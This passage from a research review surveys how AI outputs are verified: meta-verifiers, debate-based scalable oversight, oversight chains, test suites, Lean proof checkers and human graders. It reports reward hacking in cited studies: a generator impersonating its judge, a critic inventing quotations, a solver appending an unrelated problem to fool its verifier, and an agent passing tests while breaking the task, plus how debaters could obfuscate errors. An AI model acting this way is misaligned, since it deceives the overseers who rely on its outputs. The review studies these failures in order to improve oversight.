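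This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say spot checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

### False alarms and misses

Meta-verification can remove false alarms, but it cannot find errors that the verifier never reported. DeepSeek instructs the meta-verifier to accept a report that lists no errors "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, so the meta-verifier gives full marks to the last report in the table.

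During training, the expert's score makes up for this, because it reduces the reward for a report that misses a fatal error. The meta-verifier also helps indirectly, because the verifier can no longer earn a reward on a flawed proof by inventing an error and has to find a real one. However, no expert score is available when the verifier checks new proofs after training.

DeepSeek's system therefore relies on many independent attempts. In the example with 16 reviews, if each review has a 20% chance of finding an error, all 16 will miss it 2.8% of the time. If each has only a 2% chance, all 16 will miss it 72% of the time, however accurate the meta-checks are. The automatic procedure would then label the proof correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept that kind of error.

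The same limit applies to code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models that separate real bug warnings from false ones in a company's software. The best method was right 93% to 94% of the time, but it could not find bugs that the detector had missed. *AACR-Bench* (2026) includes a code reviewer that starts a separate agent to confirm each issue it reports. This is meta-verification by instruction instead of training. Such filters are useful because asking for detailed reviews can create false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers that had to explain the fault and propose a fix rejected correct code more often than those that gave only a verdict.

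For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's system reviewed each candidate proof 64 times and kept revising until a proof passed every review or the system had completed 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

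These results are stronger evidence than the rise to 0.96 because people did the grading. They show that the whole system worked, but not how much meta-verification contributed, since Shao and colleagues report no comparable system trained without it.

### Comparing reports with an expert's review

A meta-verifier can penalize a verifier for missing errors if it is given the errors the verifier should have found. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts read each proof to the end and marked which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compared each verifier's report with the expert's. This is much easier than judging a report on its own, and the meta-verifier agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

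The comparison showed that many correct verdicts had inadequate reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that sufficiently matched the expert's. The reasoning was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument.

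Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and measured the effect of each addition on 94 proofs held out from its training. Each row of the table adds to the previous one, except that the second reward replaces the first and GPT-5.5 is a separate comparison.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (β) | Invalid proofs rejected (1 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
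| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More hard proofs with expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| More correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons increased the share of invalid proofs it rejected by 4.8 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence here that checking reasons can reduce misses, but there were so few proofs that the gain amounts to at most four or five of them. Better training data made a larger difference. Most of the experts' annotations were of flawed proofs, which made the verifier too strict until the researchers added more correct proofs.

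The eight passes caught some of the remaining misses, but they mostly reached the same verdicts. If they had been independent, all eight would have accepted only about 19% of valid proofs, but they accepted 79.4%.

### Training judges of everyday answers

Proofs are unusual because experts can usually agree on whether they contain an error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to models that choose the better of two answers in conversation, programming and other tasks. The researchers split experts' explanations into separate points and measured what share of those points a model's explanation contained.

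In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response the expert preferred, but for different reasons. o3's explanation faulted the other response for exceeding the limit and leaving out the product's name, while o3-mini's cited the preferred response's emojis and its heading, which said the advertisements were short enough. o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, and o3-mini matched none.

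Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. It found 21% of the experts' reasons, down from 25% before training, and the share of its explanations that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, the judge found 37% of the experts' reasons. Its verdicts also improved, from 80.3% to 84.6% on average over two benchmarks. On creative writing, which the training did not include, the share of expert reasons it found was only 1.4 points higher than the untrained model's.

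This score for reasons penalizes omissions, which DeepSeek's does not, because the expert's list shows what is missing. But it gives no credit for a sound reason that the expert left out, and it requires an expert to write the list.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce that work. They first checked whether a model could grade critiques without a human critique for comparison. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 73% correctly without a human critique and 92% when it compared main points with one. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that models were much better at comparing a critique with an expert's than at judging it alone.

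They then trained a meta-verifier on examples with human critiques and used it to grade critiques elsewhere. Its accuracy fell during training because the judge's critiques gradually became unlike those it had learned from. Updating the meta-verifier at every step with more human-critiqued examples prevented this, and training then took 17% to 26% longer than with verdicts alone. Rewarding critiques raised the smaller judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.)

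The same drift could have affected DeepSeek's 0.96, since its meta-verifier learned from an early verifier's reports and then graded a later verifier's.

In some tasks, a program can do the meta-verification. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to check whether an image matched its description and to draw a box around any fault. A program then measured how much this box overlapped a reference box. Measuring the overlap worked as well as having a language model compare written explanations, and each comparison took about a thousandth of the time.

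They also found that when the two rewards are multiplied, a wrong verdict makes the reward zero however good the explanation is, so the model learns nothing about explaining from that attempt. Training verdicts and explanations as separate tasks avoided this. One model's benchmark score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with multiplied rewards and to 0.680 with separate ones. The verdict reward still matters, because when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the explanations, their judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

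### Another level or more votes?

Rahman and colleagues also tried a critique without a vote when they made training data for step-by-step verifiers. Having a model criticize and revise a single check raised the trained verifier's score from 63.9 to 65.8. The vote of 16 checks described in the previous section raised it to 67.5, so the critique produced about half the gain, but it took only three model calls.

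The researchers also labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdicts agreed with theirs on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks. The majority verdicts were also better training data than checks by a model that knew the right answer (66.4). Knowing the answer had led that model to approve faulty steps when the final result was right and reject sound ones when the result was wrong.

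A verifier that does well on fixed test data can still fail as a source of rewards. When Rahman and colleagues used theirs to train a problem solver, the solver learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The researchers fixed this with a simple program check that allowed only one answer and nothing after it. With that check, the best solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key.

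None of these projects trained a third model to judge the meta-verifier. Wen and colleagues tested third-order critiques, but only with people and models not trained for the task. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on expert grades and took the majority of its verdicts to make its judgments more consistent. A third model might correct some of the meta-verifier's wrong rulings on problems the verifier reported, but it would not catch problems the verifier missed.

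Better training labels for the first verifier may be more useful than a second verifier. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained verifiers on 10,634 proofs whose steps a formal proof checker had labeled. The checker is needed only to prepare the training data, and the trained verifiers can then read proofs in ordinary language. However, all the errors in the training proofs came from Claude models, so the verifiers may be worse at catching other models' mistakes.

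## Can weaker checkers in a chain oversee a stronger model?

The verifiers and meta-verifiers in the previous section learned from experts or programs that could check whether the work was right. Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to judge. One hope is to build a chain in which a trusted but weak model helps people check a slightly stronger one, which then helps them check an even stronger one.

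*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a version of this chain called recursive reward modeling. A user first trains a simple agent by rating its results. That agent helps the user rate a second, more capable agent, which helps with a third. For example, an agent trained to spot missing test cases could help a programmer rate patches from an agent that is learning to write them. The chain works only if evaluating is easier than producing, so that each assistant has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps evaluate.

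### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other. Each model answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

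Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. In a small version, Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 below 512 and 76 from there up, and the judge checks that these add up to 173.
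2. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75, so he disputes that figure.
3. Alice divides the upper half in two, Bob disputes one of the new figures, and they continue.
4. After ten divisions, a single number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice is wrong.

Alice cannot avoid this, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong too. The judge checks ten sums and tests one number, instead of testing about a thousand. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

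### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

The theorem assumes that the judge is an efficient algorithm that applies the rules correctly, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

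Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But debaters must write out their whole argument. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), for a large code change this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

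### Errors that nobody can locate

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. They encountered the problem when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater argues that the number is not prime, because a reliable test shows this and a proof shows that the test works. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which is false could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. The judge then sees two arguments, and each debater says the other's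 must be flawed.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that errors in its proof would be easy to find. In the physics debates, they found no such way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. A dishonest debater could keep adding plausible claims, each about as likely to be true as false, until some were false and neither side knew which. If one of 30 steps is wrong and the opponent can only guess, the chance of picking it is about 3%. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search or would still hold despite several errors.

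In reply, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which removes the need to find the false step. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so Bob wins.

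In the factoring example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a 50% chance of being true. Her conclusion requires both, so it fails unless she can show which estimate is wrong. In code review, Bob may be unable to find a bug but can say which parts probably contain one. Alice then needs enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test proves it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument that depends on 20 independent steps all being true is as fragile as an unchecked 20-step pipeline, because lowering each step's probability from 99% to 95% cuts the conclusion's probability from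 82% to 36%. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments.

The proofs also assume that the problem has a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no, that humans judge the smallest claims correctly, and that Bob learns a nearly ideal response to Alice's strategy. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem.

Real training may not produce such a response. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behavior. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the training method, not just to the models' size. This is hard to establish because the model was so small that it sometimes failed to give a valid probability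 before training.

### How many levels should a chain have?

Each level of a chain can fail, so a longer chain has smaller gaps to bridge but more chances to break. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. Each model has a rating for general ability, one for skill as an overseer and one for skill at defeating oversight. The overseer succeeds with probability

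1 / (1 + 10ᵈ),

where *d* is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's, divided by 400. Skill in each role rises in a straight line with general ability, between a floor for models too weak to play and a ceiling where more ability no longer helps.

A chain bridges a gap of *G* points in general ability in *n* equal steps. The model overseen at one step becomes the trusted overseer at the next, so every step must succeed. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer is *A* points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

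1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)ⁿ, where *d* = (*G*/*n* − *A*) / 400.

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| Steps | *A* = 0, *G* = 400 | *A* = 400, *G* = 400 | *A* = 1,000, *G* = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 65% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 85% |
| 5 | 1% | 48% | 92% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 34% | 93% |

With no advantage, the overseer will probably lose at every step, so adding steps lowers the chance of success. With an advantage of 400 points, the overseer beats an opponent of equal ability 91% of the time. Two steps are then better than one, but a long chain fails because no step can be more than 91% reliable. With an advantage of 1,000 points, a chain can make success likely on a task that would be almost hopeless in one step. For very large advantages, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

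Engels and colleagues also measured how skill grows in a debate game, in which two models defended opposing answers for three rounds and a third chose between them. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning, which is encouraging for oversight. But for a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was only 51.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

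The measurements used models from early 2025 or earlier and 20 questions from each of four datasets, so the exact rate matters little now. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but the experiments tested only single steps, not a chain.

### Does a critic help a weak judge?

Recent experiments have tested one link of the chain, a weaker judge helped by stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming or logic problems and defend its answers. A second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct.

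The table shows how much the judge's score improved when the judge saw the critic's output as well as the solver's. The score averages F1 for correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
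| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's view. Because these two factors were either both present or both absent in every pair, the results cannot show which one matters more.

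Where the critic helped, it reduced the false-accept rate by 7 to 10 points and barely changed the false-reject rate. A single critique produced almost all the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a more adversarial format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about science and technology, one true and one false. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after reading the debate.

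| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The contrast between people and models is less clear than the title suggests. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, so they had far more room to improve than the models did. When the researchers told half the model judges to hold true beliefs and half to hold false ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. Increasing panels of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

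A single adviser is a common alternative to debate, but it can be worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges gained more from a single adviser than from debate when the adviser was right, but lost a lot of accuracy when it was wrong, so debate was safer. Weak judges may do better still when advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with a debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. That comparison used only one pair of advisers.

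### Training against a weak judge

Critics may matter more when the judge's verdicts train the generator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. The generator had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete.

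Accuracy peaked at 74.7% when the same model also trained as a critic, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. It then stayed near that peak, which is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early trials it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply helped this weakened judge but gave the standard judge no extra benefit.

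### Agents that are mistaken, not dishonest

In most pipelines, the generator doesn't deliberately obscure its errors, so obfuscation is a smaller threat. Unintentional errors can still be hard to locate in long outputs, but a failed test can show that a patch is wrong even if no reviewer can find the faulty line.

Without an adversary, however, debate is also less effective, because it narrows a question only where the two sides disagree. A critic that makes the same mistake as the generator will agree with it, leaving the judge no disputed step to check. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred in this way, endorsing wrong answers more often than they invented objections.

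Their experiment is the closest to a working pipeline, because the critic could agree and one critique was enough. It also suggests that developers could use labeled examples to test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But in the three successful pairs, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic alone, so a developer who trusts the critic to be honest could simply let it give the verdict. The weaker judge is worth adding mainly when the stronger model might be misleading.

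A developer who expects only honest mistakes can use the strongest available model as the verifier, without working up to it through a chain of weaker ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that extra judges add no evidence when each sees only the previous judge's output.

Kenton and colleagues did not instruct their generator to fool the judge, but its training rewarded it for doing so. A developer who trains agents on the verdicts of the pipeline's own verifier should therefore expect some of the agents' errors to become adversarial.

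## Where can the chain of checking end?

If every verifier needs another verifier, the chain can continue forever, loop back to a model already in the chain, or stop at something nobody checks. No pipeline can run an endless chain, and a loop shows only that the models agree. The chain therefore has to stop at something unchecked, and its reliability depends on what that is.

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this, because errors that fool all of them will still get through. It is more useful to ask what could make the final verdict wrong, and whether the same cause would also mislead the generator. An anchor can be fallible as long as its errors don't share causes with the generator's. For example, a test run of the timezone patch can fail because of a faulty machine, but the machine is no more likely to be faulty when the generator has misunderstood time zones.

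### A ladder of anchors

*Grading the Graders* ranks verifiers by the source of the condition they check and by what a pass guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the text of the task or the code | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | An independent fact, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running code | The proposed answers are correct |
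| L3 | A single property that a program can always decide | The answers are correct and none is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout that domain |
| L5 | A verifier for any property whatever | Impossible |

L5 is impossible partly because no program can decide every question about how other programs behave. Many claims about the world also cannot be stated formally, so the paper rates fact-checking and medical diagnosis no higher than L2.

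Moving from L2 to L3 means checking for completeness as well as correctness. In one mathematics problem, the paper's agent answered 2 when the full answer was 0 and 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It could not detect the omission because it never received 0. The same thing happens with *x*² = 2*x* if someone divides both sides by *x* and loses the solution 0. Substitution tests only the proposed values. To check for missing solutions, a program has to solve the equation and compare the full set of solutions with the answer.

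The paper also argues that another model's answer is "external but not independent", because both models can make the same kinds of error. It therefore places a second model's verdict at L0, however capable that model is. This is reasonable as a claim about guarantees, but it understates how useful a second model can be, since models from different families make partly different mistakes. The levels don't measure accuracy, and the paper accepts that an L2 verifier can be right more often than an L3 one.

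The ladder is a conceptual proposal, and its case studies do not show that better anchors improve results. On 20 mathematics problems, a model working alone got all 20 right in each of three runs. With the verification system added, it got 16, 15 and 13. The model also solved all 164 problems on a standard programming test without help. These tests were too easy to reveal any gain, though the mathematics results show that a verification system can lower scores. It is also unclear whether other people would assign the same levels. Models that applied the rules agreed fairly well with one another (0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with the paper's author (0.43 to 0.55).

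### Running tests

A test's result depends on what the code does, not on a model's opinion of it, but tests check only the inputs they include. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's official tests but broke a condition stated in the task.

The task was to write a function that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library does. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying the matrix by the returned vector had to give almost the same result as multiplying the returned eigenvalue by that vector.

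For 2 × 2 matrices, the agent used a shortcut that subtracts one number from another. If the numbers are huge and nearly equal, the computer rounds the difference to zero and the vector comes out wrong. Both official correctness tests missed this because they started from the same random seed, so they tried the same single matrix of each size. A speed test used 100 more matrices of each size but didn't check the answers.

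A verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke the condition. That matrix had entries as large as 10²³, so few users would encounter the bug, but the task did not exclude such numbers. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, meaning that it earned the reward without doing the task. Carelessness could also explain it. The agent kept the shortcut even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix.

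### Evidence that anyone can rerun

The verifier that found this bug does more than give a score. It saves the matrix, the program's output and both sides of the failed comparison, so anyone who doubts the verdict can repeat the calculation. It works in four stages:

1. One model rewrites the agent's run as a set of separate claims. Another lists what an acceptable result must satisfy, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot reduce the goal to "the provided tests pass".
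2. A critic looks for a bad result that would meet the listed requirements, or a good one that would fail them.
3. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, a second runs it and a third reviews the evidence.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. A crash or a missing check never counts as a pass.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, the verifier had to pick a successful run. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the others all five runs had succeeded or all five had failed.

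| How the system chose | Successes on all 89 tasks | Successes on the 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the same model | 74 | 24 |
| Scores, best published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The lead is six tasks over scores from the same model, but only about two over the best published version. The scoring was also generous, because a task counted as a success if any run tied for first place was correct. A pipeline that had to deliver one run might do worse.

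The researchers also let the verifier send objections to an agent while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 on its own, but took about ten times as long. The agent working alone did not get that extra time, so some of the gain may come from working longer, as with the uninformative rejections in the earlier coding experiments.

Rerunnable evidence shows what a check found, but a model still decides what to check and how to interpret the task. On two of the six mixed tasks that the verifier got wrong, it rejected correct runs because it read an instruction too literally. In one case, the task named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a program that also imported a standard module. A stronger model made the same mistake. On two other tasks, the verifier could not run the decisive checks.

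### A small proof checker

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step. One small component, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid, so a reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge made the proof with the company's model Claude, and it has 17 million lines. The Lean community certified it the next day, although nobody could have read it in that time. The certification, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on four findings:

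- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the files prove is exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison programs.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the details of one set of outside checks, run at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled. The checkers read an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the proof files could interfere with them. A checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. An older version of con-leche did not support one of the proof's definitions, so it reported a refusal rather than a verdict on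 the proof.

A proof checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the false proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old copy of nanoda did check that part, but accepted the proof because of a separate bug. The developers had already fixed that bug, so a current copy would have caught the error.

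In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This supports using several checkers, provided they are up to date.

Developers can also prove that a checker is correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says Claude wrote the checker con-leche under close supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The guarantee still depends on standard set theory being consistent and on the compiler and other supporting software working. To reduce the software risk, the developers made a second version in another programming language,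 since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

Claude helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This overlap would be a serious weakness if Claude had simply reviewed the proof. But Lean's official kernel and Chris Bailey's nanoda also accepted the proof, and neither relies on Claude's judgment. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

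### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. It compiles without errors, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

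A sound checker would reject any proof of that false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because the checker accepts its proof. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume it did.

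For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the work is small. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements, including related results, or 24 with the list of axioms. The main statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Even this short statement had a problem at first. The formal version came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean assigns it a value there. The first version did not exclude 1. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. Two mathematicians pointed this out, and the final version excludes 1. The assigned value is about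 −0.977, so the omission would have done no harm.

Other statements are much harder to read. The Xena post discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is the proof, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

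A correct formal proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written argument. A model that translates a proof into Lean can change the reasoning until Lean accepts the proof. This matters to readers who want to rely on the written argument, but not to those who only need to know that the formal theorem is true.

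Software has the same problem. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, asks who will write the propositions that agents prove about programs, and expects programmers to leave this to the agents too. The proof would then show that the program satisfies a model's interpretation of the request. Some requirements, such as that a warning must appear "in a prominent fashion", may be impossible to state precisely.

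### Outside evidence

Most claims in a research report have no test suite or formal proof, but a verifier can compare them with something the generator did not produce, such as a published document, a laboratory result or a database record. A program can confirm that a cited document exists and contains a quoted sentence. Deciding whether the sentence supports the claim takes judgment, so a fact-checker that retrieves documents may still depend on a model for its verdict.

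The evidence must also come from outside the work being checked. In one task that Sun and colleagues examined, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier checked the answer against the agent's own recorded ranking and passed it. A stronger model avoided this mistake by reporting only what the record showed, that the agent had ranked this document fifth, and it did not give the answer a full pass.

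Records from outside the model can also be false. *Grading the Graders* cites a test of a gate that let agents act only if the platform held a record of the user's confirmation. With genuine records, the gate blocked every unauthorized action, but when 10% of the records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Even a genuine confirmation shows only that someone authorized an action, not that it was wise or succeeded.

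When the judgment cannot be automated, a pipeline can still record the basis for it so that it can be checked later. Matsakis has coding agents write an evidence file for each requirement, with their reasoning and the functions and tests they relied on. A program checks that the file exists and that the listed code is still current. If the code changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. No program checks the reasoning, but a person or a better model can review it later. Matsakis presents the technique as promising but does not report how many errors it catches.

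### People as the anchor

Many chains end with a person, as DeepSeek's did when experts graded the proofs that trained its verifier. People can decide what a task was meant to achieve, which no test or proof checker can do, but they also miss errors. In a study of fictional medical cases in *Grading the Graders*, a simple rule for catching diagnoses made without enough laboratory data flagged three overconfident ones. A human reviewer had marked one of the three correct.

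People's standards can also change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that turned their grades of a model's outputs into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of error, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to produce.

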